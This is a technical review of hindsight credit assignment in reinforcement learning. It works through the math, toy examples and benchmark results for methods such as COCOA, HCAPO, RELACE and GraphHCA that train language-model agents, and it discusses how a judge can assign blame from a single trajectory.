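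The variance theorem also holds for longer tasks in which the only reward comes at the end, but not for all tasks. Ramesh and colleagues give a counterexample with three equally likely actions. Each earns 1 point immediately. The first then always loses 5 points, the second loses 5 or 15 with equal probability, and the third always loses 15. COCOA's variance is 36.22 and R-HCA's is 44.44.

The difference comes from the immediate point, which is the same for every action and so doesn't help distinguish between them. R-HCA cancels this point, while COCOA adds it to the estimate, where it partly offsets the large negative rewards that follow, much as a baseline would. This benefit is accidental, because an immediate loss of 1 point would have raised COCOA's variance instead.

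R-HCA also learned fastest in the umbrella task when the agents had to learn h. COCOA came second, and both beat actor-critic methods, which use a learned value function to pass credit back through time. State conditioning did no better than the actor-critic methods.

To find out when hindsight is worth the effort, Ramesh and colleagues built a game in which a paddle must catch a falling fruit after 39 steps. The paddle freezes after a set number of steps, and the earlier it freezes, the longer the delay between the last useful action and the result. A catch earns 1 point and a miss loses 1. Every step before the last also randomly adds or subtracts 1.5 or 0.5 points, depending on the version. In the 1.5-point version, this noise gives the total score a standard deviation of about 9 points.

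With this much noise and the paddle frozen after four steps, the actor-critic method failed almost completely, while R-HCA did well. When the paddle could move until almost the end, the two were about equal. With the smaller noise, the actor-critic method was best for nearly every freezing time. R-HCA performed about the same in all these settings.

In two standard tasks with frequent feedback, the hindsight methods had no advantage. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, R-HCA, COCOA and the actor-critic method all came close to the maximum, and the actor-critic method was slightly faster. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the actor-critic method was far better than all the hindsight methods. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that a hindsight model cannot easily identify which action caused the reward in Lunar Lander because that reward combines speed, tilt and leg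 contact.

### How learned hindsight models go wrong

A learned h that lags behind a changing policy is especially harmful when rewards are negative. Many policies give each action a score and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For such a policy, the all-actions form of hindsight credit changes the score of action a in proportion to

reward × [h(a|s, outcome) − π(a|s)]

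If the outcome carries no information about the action, the exact h equals π and the policy doesn't change. But a learned model of h that lags behind the policy will still differ from π. Suppose the agent now chooses A 60% of the time, but the model still gives each tool a probability of 50% whatever the outcome. The bracket is then −0.1 for A. Positive rewards pull the policy back towards 50%, while negative rewards push it further towards A and widen the gap. With negative rewards, the agent could therefore end up always choosing A, or always choosing B if it had started with B at 60%, regardless of which tool is better.

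Alipov and colleagues observed this collapse when they applied state-conditioned hindsight to Atari video games. They reproduced it in Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air, by adding a 5-point penalty for dropping the ball. A learning rate high enough to keep up with the policy may also cause the model to overfit the few recent runs it can use.

Small denominators can magnify these errors. In the softmax update above, the division by π cancels, so an error of 0.01 in h stays an error of 0.01. In the return-conditioned formula, (1 − π/h) × return, the division by h remains. If π is 0.5, the true h is 0.05 and the return is 1, the credit is −9, but estimating h as 0.02 changes it to −24.

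A learned h can also make confident mistakes. In Breakout and Demon Attack, Alipov and colleagues found periods in which the model badly mispredicted the agent's actions. They suspect that it had learned to rely on the position of the player's paddle or cannon, an easy clue to recent moves, rather than on what had earned the reward. In BeamRider, a shooting game, the model credited every action that kept the ship in place just before a hit. Those actions had not caused the hit, but they made the exact final image more likely. An exact h would make this last mistake too, because it comes from conditioning on the whole state.

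### Starting from the current policy

Alipov and colleagues' model starts from the current policy's probabilities, so h stays close to π and the updates stay close to zero until the model has learned a useful correction. Early in training on BeamRider, when the agent was still acting almost at random, the model learned to use information about the future.

They also tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent must cross ice without falling into holes, with 100 training runs per method. Starting from the policy worked better than ordinary state conditioning. But when the agent lost 1 point for falling, it learned to avoid the holes and never crossed the ice. Adding the change in estimated V to each reward solved this, because the adjusted rewards average about zero instead of staying negative.

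With both changes, hindsight credit did better than a standard actor-critic method on 10 of 32 Atari games, about the same on 8 and worse on 12, and it learned nothing on the other two. These counts include a version that capped h at three times π, which prevented a collapse in Breakout but hurt performance in some games where the unclipped method already worked well. Each method had only three training runs per game, so some smaller differences could be luck.

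Better credit assignment may not explain every gain. In StarGunner, an actor-critic method that looked only five steps ahead did as well as hindsight credit, so the learned model may have done little more than ignore distant rewards. But in BeamRider, hindsight credit beat all four fixed look-ahead lengths that Alipov and colleagues tried.

### Stabilizing the ratio

Velu and colleagues' method, Hindsight-DICE, trains another network to estimate the ratio of π to h in the return-conditioned formula, instead of dividing π by h directly. It limits that network's output to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the estimated probability of the return.

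Hindsight-DICE was tested mainly on tasks that gave the total reward only at the end. It learned faster and reached higher returns than direct division, clipped division and PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, in two grid worlds, Lunar Lander and two of four simulated robot tasks. In the other two robot tasks, it did about as well as PPO and clipped division. When a simulated running robot received its usual frequent rewards, Hindsight-DICE learned much more slowly than PPO. Each result is an average of three training runs.

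The stabilized ratios seem to have lost most of the correction, however. Velu and colleagues list the ratios from a trained agent in one square of a grid world, where moving left leads into a fire and moving right leads to a diamond. The credit columns apply their formula, (1 − ratio) × return:

| Action | Return | π | Learned h | Direct ratio | Credit | Stabilized ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
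| Left | −100 | 0.002 | 0.349 | 0.006 | −99 | 0.139 | −86 |
| Left | 69 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.013 | +68 | 0.015 | +68 |
| Right | −100 | 0.845 | 0.210 | 4.019 | +302 | 0.139 | −86 |
| Right | 69 | 0.845 | 0.434 | 1.949 | −65 | 0.014 | +68 |

The direct ratios produce a credit of +302 for moving right in a run that ended at −100, and such swings make learning unstable. The stabilized ratios avoid these swings, but for a given return they are almost the same for both actions, so the credit is close to the return, as in REINFORCE without a baseline. This result comes from only one square, but it gives some reason to doubt that more accurate credit explains the faster learning.

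The direct ratios don't look reliable either. The average of h over all returns must equal π. The agent moves left 0.2% of the time, so if h for moving left is 0.163 at a return of 69, that return can occur in at most about 1.2% of runs from this square. But Velu and colleagues describe a return like 69 as a likely result of moving right, which the agent does 84.5% of the time.

Velu and colleagues also found that performance hardly changed when they updated the hindsight model and its companion networks up to 50 times less often than the policy, using data from earlier policies as well. They suggest that having more data compensated for some of it being old. But if the ratios barely depend on the action, out-of-date ratios would also make little difference.

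The proofs guarantee correct averages only when the ratios are exact, but inaccurate ratios can still be useful. In the key-and-door task, Meulemans and colleagues compared each method's estimates with the true gradient and found that COCOA's had the highest signal-to-noise ratio, even when the ratios it used were substantially biased. State conditioning with exact ratios was unbiased in the same task, but too noisy to learn from.

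## Training language-model agents with outcome-conditioned credit

At each step, a language-model agent acts by writing some reasoning and then a command, such as a search query or an instruction to open a fridge. This makes h hard to learn in the usual way, because a classifier needs many examples of the same action and a long passage almost never recurs word for word. The probabilities are also tiny. If each token (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time) has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token passage has a probability of about 0.00003.

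The passage's π is the easy part of the ratio to calculate. The model processes the passage it has already written and returns the probability of each token, and π is the product of these probabilities. But h is the share of successful runs from the same state that contain the passage, and estimating it by counting would take an enormous number of runs. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore obtain h, or a substitute for it, without counting, though each keeps only part of the correction.

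### Scoring an action with the outcome in the prompt

HCAPO (Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), which Tan and colleagues released in March 2026, uses the agent's model to estimate h. After a successful run, it adds the final state to the prompt of each earlier step and calculates the probability the model now assigns to the action the agent took. This takes about 8% of the training time because the model only processes existing text.

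Tan and colleagues divide this score by the average hindsight score over all the steps of the run. They regard the action's original probability as intractable because language allows too many possible actions, so they do not divide by it.

Suppose a successful run has two steps. At the first, only one action is possible, so its probability is 1 both under the policy (π) and given success (h). At the second, the agent's overall chance of success is 30%, but one action raises it to 90%, and the agent chooses that action 20% of the time. Of every 100 runs, 18 succeed with this action and 12 without it, so h is 18/30 = 0.6. The true ratio h/π is therefore 1 for the forced step and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the decisive one. HCAPO instead divides each step's h by the average of the two, 0.8, which gives the forced step a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the decisive step a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The forced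 step then gets more credit than the decisive one, the reverse of the order given by the true ratios.

The denominator in HCAPO is an average of h over many actions in many states, all with the same outcome. Tan and colleagues justify it with the identity that π is the average of h over all possible outcomes, which is correct but applies to a single action in a single state. Dividing by HCAPO's average favours the actions to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if their probability was just as high before the outcome was known.

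Some features of the method limit the damage. A forced step, meaning one that involved no choice, cannot become more probable, so its extra credit does not change the policy. HCAPO also sets negative step credit to zero in successful runs and adds the ordinary GRPO credit, so the decisive action still becomes more likely, though it gets less extra credit than a forced step.

The weights also stay close to 1. Tan and colleagues average the log probabilities of an action's tokens, so that long actions do not automatically score low, and divide the result by 5 before exponentiating it. If an action has 20 tokens and its probability triples once the outcome is in the prompt, its score rises by only about 1%. They also keep every weight between 0.8 and 1.2. In failed runs, the weights have no effect because the reward they multiply is zero, so they cannot help find the step at which a run went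 wrong.

### Restoring the original probability

Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, put the original probability back. Their method, released in October 2026, scores each action under both prompts and divides the hindsight score by the original one. It then divides each ratio by the run's average ratio, which is 2 in the example, and applies the same limits of 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows the weights before those limits, using exact probabilities:

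| Step | π | h | True ratio | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one possible action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Decisive action | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

RELACE puts the two steps in the right order. But dividing by the run's average discards the overall level of the ratios, so a run where both ratios are 3 gets the same weights as one where both are 1.

RELACE also compares each action's weighted return with those of other actions the agent took in closely matching states. An action in a failed run can then get negative credit if other runs succeeded from the same state. The comparison comes from GiGPO, a 2025 method that applies it to unweighted returns.

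RELACE makes the same double-counting error as HCAPO because both multiply the return of the action taken by a form of h/π. The correct multiplier for that return is 1 − π/h, and RELACE already calculates a score for both π and h. With exact probabilities, this multiplier would be 0 for the forced step and 1 − 0.2/0.6 = 0.67 for the decisive one.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge that their weights "represent retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution" and that the identity behind hindsight credit does not make their estimator unbiased. Zhang describes HCAPO's credit as relative to the model that produces it, because knowing an outcome does not by itself separate luck from contribution. A stronger claim about contribution would need evidence from runs that restart from the same saved state with different actions.

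*How Much, Then Where* (2026) describes a method that also keeps the original probability but conditions on the environment's next response instead of the final result. A frozen copy of the policy scores each token of an action with and without that response placed before it. The gap between the two log probabilities measures how much the response reveals about the token. In ALFWorld, the response may be that the agent has picked up an apple from the shelf, which almost identifies the action. Then h is close to 1 and the ratio is close to 1/π, so the gap mostly measures how unexpected the action was. The gap may be useful for dividing an action's credit among its tokens, but it does not measure whether the action helped.

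### What a prompted score measures

A model with the outcome in its prompt gives the probability that it would write the action next. This can differ from the hindsight distribution, which describes the policy's past runs, because the model may treat the outcome as a goal to reach rather than as evidence about what happened.

RELACE's prompt makes this likely because it replaces the original task with an instruction to reach the exact final page or observation. Suppose two routes always lead to that page and the agent takes the longer one 90% of the time. Reaching the page gives no information about which route the agent took, so both ratios should be 1. But a model told to plan a way to the page might choose the shorter route 80% of the time. The ratios would then be 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the shorter route and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for the longer one. These ratios may be useful for improving the agent,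 but they are based on how the model would plan, not on how the policy's runs turned out.

The identity behind HCAPO's denominator offers a simple test for such a mismatch. Averaged over the outcomes that really follow from a state, h must give back the policy:

Σ P(outcome|s) × h(a|s, outcome) = π(a|s)

Each term on the left is the probability that the agent takes the action and then gets that outcome. Summing these terms over all outcomes gives the probability that the agent takes the action. For tool A, the sum is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, which matches the agent's probability of choosing that tool.

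Suppose a prompted model gives A a probability of 0.9 when the prompt reports a success and 0.3 when it reports a failure. These probabilities average 0.75 over all runs, but the agent chooses A only half the time, so they cannot be its hindsight probabilities. If the agent used them, the ratio for A after a success would be 1.8, and the estimate of Q would be 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35, although no run can earn more than 1.

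To test a real agent, a researcher would choose a state and an action, then run the policy from that state many times without fixing the first action. The researcher would then put each final outcome into the prompt and average the probabilities the model assigns to the chosen action. The outcomes must include failures, so HCAPO's scores for successful outcomes would not be enough. The test also needs the probability of the whole action, because scores based on per-token averages do not add up to 1 over all possible actions and so need not satisfy the identity.

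Failing this test rules out a score as the hindsight distribution, but a wrong score can still pass. A model that ignores the outcome passes because it always returns π. A model that gives tool A a probability of 0.4 after a success and 0.8 after a failure also passes, even though it reverses the tools' effects. A complete check would compare the scores with how often the agent took each action in successful and in failed runs.

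Tan and colleagues state the identity but do not report testing it. RELACE's training logs provide indirect evidence about whether it holds. On average, knowing the outcome cannot make the agent's action harder to predict, so a true h must average at least as high as π over the actions taken. For the two tools, h averages 0.56 and π averages 0.5.

RELACE's logs show the opposite pattern. On WebShop, the average hindsight score was 0.24 over the first ten training steps and 0.79 over the last ten, while the action score, apparently the one under the original prompt, stayed near 0.9. The new prompt seems to have made the agent's actions look less likely, perhaps because it changed the task. The evidence is only suggestive because the rule holds for probabilities and these are per-token scores, but Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that adding hindsight takes the model somewhat outside its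 usual data.

### Success probabilities from pooled runs

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid prompted scores altogether. Their method, released in September 2026, starts from Bayes' rule, which makes the ratio for success equal to P(success|s, a) / P(success|s). In a deterministic environment, the chance of success after an action is simply the chance of success from the next state, s′, so

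h(a|s, success) / π(a|s) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

where Φ is the probability that the current policy succeeds from a given state. The derivation assumes that every run ends in success or failure and that transitions are deterministic. It also assumes that the chance of success depends only on the environment's current state, regardless of what the agent did earlier or how many steps it has used. This last assumption is only approximate for a language-model agent with a step limit, whose prompt includes its recent history.

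In such a task Φ is the same as V, so the hindsight ratio becomes a comparison of ordinary state values. The difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would be the exact advantage. Zhu and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the ratio:

credit = log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s)

In the two-step run above, the forced step leaves Φ at 0.3 and receives zero credit. The decisive step raises Φ to 0.9 and receives a credit of log 3, or about 1.1. The credits over a run add up to the total change in log Φ. Because this credit does not multiply the run's return, the method avoids the double-counting error.

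To estimate Φ, GraphHCA merges eight runs of the same task into a graph in which identical states share a node. A success has a value of 1 and a failure 0. The value of any other state is 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it. The estimate needs no extra language-model calls and takes less than 0.1% of the training time.

The factor of 0.95 is a discount, separate from the hindsight ratio. Merging states erases the record of how long each run took, so without a discount a detour might go unpenalized. The discount also guarantees a single solution when the graph contains loops, but it adds a bias toward speed. For example, a state two steps from the end with an 80% chance of success gets 0.95² × 0.8 = 0.72, while a state ten steps from a certain success gets 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

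Eight runs can also give crude estimates. If a state and everything after it appear in only one run, the state's estimated value depends entirely on how that run ended, including any luck.

The logarithm causes a further problem when transitions are random, because the ratio Φ(s′)/Φ(s) would be correct on average but its logarithm would not. Suppose a safe action always leads to a state with a 30% chance of success. A risky action leads equally often to a state with a 90% chance and to a state with no chance, so it succeeds 45% of the time and is better. GraphHCA replaces values below 0.01 with 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. The average log value is then −1.2 for the safe action and −2.4 for the risky one, so the step credit is higher for the worse action even when the probabilities are exact.

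In its last stage, GraphHCA standardizes the credits of all the actions the agent took from the same state, which discards the size of the ratio. If two actions are equally common, their standardized credits are always about +1 and −1, whether their success rates differ by 60 percentage points or by 1.

### Turning written feedback into credit

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), from NeurIPS 2025, describes a method called RICL that puts written feedback into the prompt instead of the outcome. For each state in a finished run, a second model, the reflector, reads what happened afterward and writes advice for that state. The policy model then gives the probability of each possible action with and without the advice. An action's credit is the log ratio of these two probabilities, averaged over several runs and shifted by a constant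 for each state. RICL needs a list of possible actions to calculate that constant.

RICL keeps both probabilities but does not multiply their ratio by the return. The reflector therefore has to turn a failure into advice against the actions that caused it. An exact hindsight distribution would not do this, because after a failure it gives the highest ratios to the actions that made failure more likely. For the two tools, averaging the logarithms of the exact ratios over all runs gives −0.09 for A and −0.05 for B, which favours B, the worse tool.

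The paper offers a theorem in support of the method. For any two policies, some reward function exists that makes the logarithm of their ratio proportional to an advantage, once the constant for each state is included. A short argument shows why:

1. In each state, shift the log ratios so that they average zero over the original policy's actions.
2. Define a reward function that pays the agent exactly this amount for each action.
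3. Under that reward, every state has a value of 0, so each action's advantage equals its payment.

The argument also holds when the reflector's advice is bad. Suppose the reflector recommends tool B, and the policy's probability of choosing B rises from 50% to 90%. The shifted log ratios are +1.1 for B and −1.1 for A. These are correct advantages for some reward function, but A earns more of the task's actual reward. The theorem therefore cannot show that RICL's credit is right for the task.

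Better evidence comes from a task whose true advantages are known. In the master's thesis *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent and Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, which contains an earlier version of this work, Chen (2025) tested RICL in a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. RICL's estimates from about 10 runs were roughly as accurate as those from averaging the returns of 1,000 runs. Unlike ordinary averaging, the reflector can draw on general knowledge about keys and doors. RICL also credited some early moves toward the key that a verbal credit-assignment method missed.

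This compares the assigned credit with its true value, which a success rate cannot do. But the corridor is a simple task in which sound actions rarely fail by chance. More runs would also reduce the error of ordinary averaging, while a mistaken assumption in the reflector could persist however many runs it processed.

Feedback worked better on the run it was based on than on other runs. In a test with 1,000 runs in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, RICL predicted an expert's actions 7.2% more accurately when the policy used the feedback in the same states the reflector had been given.

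RICOL, a training method built on RICL, did about as well as PPO on four BabyAI tasks. It needed about a tenth as many environment steps as PPO with a language model of similar size. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reflector was the larger GPT-4o mini. A second stage of training used the real rewards, so RICL's credit assignment alone does not explain the final results.

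RICOL's training also worked in a test that replaced the written feedback with labels marking each action as right or wrong, even when 30% of the labels were wrong at random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but a reflector that attributed every chance failure to tool A would keep making the same mistake.

### Benchmark gains and their causes

HCAPO, RELACE and GraphHCA all trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, next to the figures for GRPO in the same paper:

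| Method | Model size | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 1.5B | 72.8 | 87.0 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| HCAPO | 7B | 77.6 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| RELACE | 1.5B | 77.86 | 96.35 | 71.35 | 79.43 |
| RELACE | 7B | 83.33 | 97.66 | 75.00 | 82.29 |
| GraphHCA | 1.5B | 71.1 | 95.7 | 64.1 | 81.3 |
| GraphHCA | 7B | 73.4 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 82.4 |

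All three methods beat GRPO in their own papers. GraphHCA also beat it on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, 84.0% to 71.1%. The gains over other methods with step-level credit are smaller. On WebShop, GraphHCA with the 1.5B model tied with GraphGPO, which scores actions by how much closer they bring the agent to the goal.

GRPO's results with the 7B model on WebShop range from 66.1% to 75.4% across papers, a wider gap than HCAPO's 7.7-point gain over GRPO. HCAPO's 73.8% is below the GRPO figures in both later papers. Its lead on ALFWorld is more secure, since its 91.4% is at least 8 points above all three GRPO figures for the same model.

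Some of this variation comes from combining results across papers. Tan and colleagues copied their baseline figures from the papers on GiGPO and EMPG, another training method for such agents. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took theirs from the papers on GraphGPO and HCAPO, and the HCAPO figures in GraphHCA's table match those Tan and colleagues published. Such comparisons can reflect differences in code and settings as well as in credit assignment.

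One such setting is the discount. RELACE multiplies the return by 0.6 for each remaining step, while its GiGPO baseline uses 0.95. At 0.6, a success three steps away is worth 0.22 and one six steps away is worth 0.05. At 0.95, the values are 0.86 and 0.74. RELACE therefore favours short routes much more strongly, which could explain part of its lead over GiGPO.

Ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, give better evidence about causes. Tan and colleagues varied the weight of HCAPO's step credit relative to GRPO's credit. With the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 72.8% at a weight of 0 to 79.7% at 0.2, 84.4% at 0.5 and 87.0% at 1.

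But setting the weight to 0 removes the discounted return as well as the hindsight scores. Over a ten-step run, HCAPO's discount of 0.95 changes the return by a factor of about 1.6, while its hindsight weights can differ by a factor of at most 1.5. Discounting alone might therefore produce much of the gain. It would also encourage shorter runs, and HCAPO's runs on WebShop averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Testing a version with the discount but without the hindsight scores would separate the two effects.

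Tan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes gave low scores to necessary preparation, such as walking to a place or opening an object, so they tried averaging each step's credit with that of the next step. This raised success on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9% with the 7B model but made almost no difference with the 1.5B model (87.0% and 87.2%). Averaging blurs the distinction between neighbouring steps, so the improvement suggests that the original scores did not place credit very precisely.

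The most useful comparison for RELACE removes the original probability from the denominator and weights returns by the hindsight score alone. This lowered the 1.5B model's success rate on WebShop from 79.43% to 75.78%. The drop supports dividing by the original probability, but it is not much larger than the standard deviation of RELACE's result, 2.74 points. Success fell to 60.94% when the weight was applied to an action's own return but not to the group average that RELACE subtracts from it.

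Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest test of success probabilities. They replaced the average over next states with the value of the best next state and left the rest of the method unchanged. Success on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, which suggests that how often each continuation succeeds matters. Reducing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.55 lowered success to 90.7%. The agent reached 92.5% with the step credit alone and 71.1% with GRPO's credit alone.

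These results show that biased credit can help an agent learn, but they don't show that the credit is correct. HCAPO and RELACE would give opposite credit in the two-step example, yet both have large reported gains over GRPO. Biased credit can raise the success rate if it usually favours better actions. All three methods also keep GRPO's credit for the whole run.

The benchmarks also involve little chance. GraphHCA's formula assumes that in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, the same action in the same state always has the same result. In ALFWorld, luck comes mainly from hidden information and should largely average out over many rooms. Choosing between the two tools would be a harder test, because the better choice fails one time in ten. Even there, the final success rate would be a weak test of bias, because an agent that makes the double-counting error still learns to choose A.

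## What a judge cannot learn from reading one trajectory

Someone who reads a single failed run to find the mistake cannot rely on errors cancelling over thousands of runs, as they can in training. Any correction has to come from that one record or from what the reader already knows. The corrections for outcome conditioning use four kinds of information, and a finished record contains little of any of them:

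| What the corrections use | For the two tools | What one record contains |
|---|---|---|
| How often the policy takes each action | A in half of the runs | The action it took this time |
| How likely the outcome is after each action | Failure: 10% after A, 40% after B | One outcome after one action |
| Which later events the action did not influence | Whether outages are as common with A as with B | The outage, but not whether it would have happened anyway |
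| How the run came up for review | Every run, or only failures | Usually nothing |

For a language model, π is easy to calculate, but the transcript doesn't show the chance that tool B would also have failed. The judge has to estimate that from prior knowledge. This is easy when an agent deletes a file and then tries to open it, and much harder when the agent calls an unfamiliar tool.

Even an unlimited number of transcripts may not be enough. Zhang proves this with an example in which something missing from the log determines the agent's choice. Suppose an agent follows an unrecorded signal to pick between two servers, and every run succeeds. The logs would be identical whether server 1 always works and server 2 works only when the signal points to it, or the servers' roles are swapped. But server 1 is better by 50 percentage points in the first case and worse by 50 in the second.

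### Counting failures blames the more common tool

Suppose the agent has learned to use tool A in 95% of its runs. On average, 1,000 runs then look like this:

| Tool | Runs | Failures | Share of runs | Share of failures | Hindsight ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 95 | 95% | 83% | 0.87 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 5% | 17% | 3.48 |

A reviewer who reads the 115 failures and blames whichever tool the agent used will blame A in 83% of them, although A is the better tool. The hindsight ratio, which is a tool's share of failures divided by its share of runs, is four times as high for B as for A because B fails four times as often.

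A reviewer who sees only the failures cannot tell that B fails more often than A. If the agent had used each tool in half of its runs, A's 83% share of the failures would mean that A failed almost five times as often as B. A reviewer who also knows how often the agent uses each tool can work out that B fails four times as often as A, but still needs the overall failure rate to tell whether A and B fail 10% and 40% of the time or 1% and 4%.

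How failures are reported can also distort the comparison. If users report every failure of A but only a quarter of B's, the reviewer receives 95 failures with A and 5 with B. Both ratios are then 1, which hides B's higher failure rate.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports a real case of the base-rate problem in ActBench, a collection of runs in which harmful content is meant to make an agent act unsafely. The content reached the agent through a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but it was delivered that way in 84.6% of the tasks, so the ratio is almost exactly 1. The first figure alone therefore does not show a weakness in how agents treat such services. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. Pakhomov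 and Nijkamp conclude that the data do not show which route is more dangerous.

### When an outcome is legitimate evidence

A judge can still have good reason to consider outcomes. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Hedden argues that people are often right to think an event was more predictable once they know that it happened. In one example, a juror has to decide how likely a train derailment was, given what the railroad company knew. Learning that a train did derail can rationally raise the juror's estimate.

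The derailment is evidence about what the company knew. A long-time employee may have seen problems with the track that the court's documents omit, and such warnings are more common before real derailments. The same reasoning applies to an agent with an incomplete log. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent saw a warning about tool A, and that A fails 50% of the time when there is a warning and 10% of the time when there isn't. If A fails, the chance that the agent saw a warning rises to 56%.

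The derailment is also evidence about how to interpret the facts that everyone knew. Hedden imagines someone who isn't sure which of two formulas is right for estimating a person's risk of cancer. One gives 99.9% and the other 0.1%. If that person then gets cancer, the first formula is probably right. Likewise, suppose a judge thinks A's failure rate is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. After one failure, the judge should think there is an 80% chance that the rate is 40%, which raises A's expected failure rate from 25% to 34%.

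Both arguments apply only when the judge is uncertain. If the log contains everything the agent read, the failure can't be evidence of a warning missing from the log. If hundreds of earlier runs have established that A fails 10% of the time, one more failure should barely change that estimate. Hedden also assumes that evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, and accepts that people can shift their views too far or for bad reasons, such as protecting their self-esteem. *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* supports some adjustment after a failure, but the right size depends on prior probabilities that the log doesn't contain.

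How far this undermines the psychological research is disputed. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* replies that the researchers often recognise Hedden's two principles and use them in their explanations. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* defends a related shift in memory, such as when someone who gave an event a 60% chance later recalls having said 70%. According to the essay, this shift is reasonable if the person was never sure of their original probability. A judge can avoid that uncertainty by writing down a probability before reading the result.

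Courts face the same problem. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* (2016) that bad outcomes can indicate bad decisions, and proposes a framework for when a jury should hear about an outcome and how much weight to give it.

Economists have worked out when it makes sense to pay people by results. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries. The best contract rewards or penalizes each result according to

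f_a(x, a) / f(x, a)

where f(x, a) is the probability of result x given effort a, and f_a is how quickly that probability changes as effort increases. Like the hindsight ratio, this measures how strongly the result depends on the action. If a natural disaster destroys a farm's crop whatever the workers do, the quantity is zero, and they should not be held responsible for the loss.

Holmstrom also proves the informativeness principle: an extra signal is worth including in the contract if and only if it carries information about effort beyond what the result provides. For example, if a repairman maintains only some of a machine's parts, his pay should depend on which part broke. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends the principle to cases where Holmstrom's mathematical method may not apply.

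The employer in this model knows how effort affects results but not how hard the worker tried. Someone reading a transcript usually knows what the agent did but not how well that action generally works. Holmstrom shows that an employer who can see the action does not need the result to enforce the right one. The principle therefore justifies using outcomes to detect what a log omits, such as a check the agent may have skipped, but not blaming a fully recorded choice of tool A because A failed.

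### Asking whether each action helped

Sometimes the rest of the record directly shows what an action did. Liu and colleagues tested whether judges can use this information to train an agent. They compared three general language models with three decision models, which answer a question with a choice or a score instead of text. All six did badly as agents in ALFWorld when one goal had to come before another. JEV, the decision model they later used for training, completed 70.8% of the tasks with two independent goals but only 14.7% of those with a required order.

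JEV could still identify the steps it kept skipping. When Liu and colleagues removed the goal of placing the object, the probability JEV gave to the necessary steps, such as heating it, rose from 14.6% to 77.6%.

They then used JEV to score every action of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during training and added half of each score, measured from the group's average, to the GRPO credit. JEV saw either the run up to the action or the whole run, without the label for success or failure. It answered one of two questions: how likely the task was to succeed if the agent took this action and then followed its policy, or whether the action made a useful contribution. The second question came with a warning that "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress", and that later success does not justify a detour. The table shows the percentage of tasks the trained agents completed:

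| What JEV saw | Question | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores from JEV (GRPO) | | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Run up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| Run up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9 | 71.4 |

An accurate answer to the question about success, based only on the run so far, would be Q(s, a). Adding it to the credit would keep the average update pointing in the right direction. But a judge who has seen the whole run can answer with the outcome, which is the same for every step. In ALFWorld, JEV's average score on this question was 0.63 for steps that completed a subgoal and 0.58 for steps that changed nothing. When the question was whether the action helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

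The comparison between questions is more convincing than the comparison with GRPO. Liu and colleagues took their GRPO figures from the GiGPO paper. On WebShop, all four versions beat GRPO by about 10 points or more, even the one whose scores separated steps poorly in ALFWorld. Differences in training set-up may explain part of that gain. In RELACE's comparison, GRPO scores 71.35% on WebShop with the same model, nearly equal to JEV's best result. But on ALFWorld, 82.9% is at least 5 points above the GRPO figures in the HCAPO, RELACE and GraphHCA papers.

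Seeing the whole run also gives a fairly small advantage, about 4 points over the better of the two shorter views on each benchmark. The three evaluations behind each figure used the same trained agent, so they do not measure how much results vary between training runs.

ALFWorld suits this kind of judge because its commands have deterministic effects. One record is therefore enough to learn what an action does, and the judge can use common sense about kitchens to predict what most of the alternatives would have done. JEV scored opening the microwave at 0.20 before seeing what came next, and at 0.76 after reading the whole run, in which the agent heated a mug.

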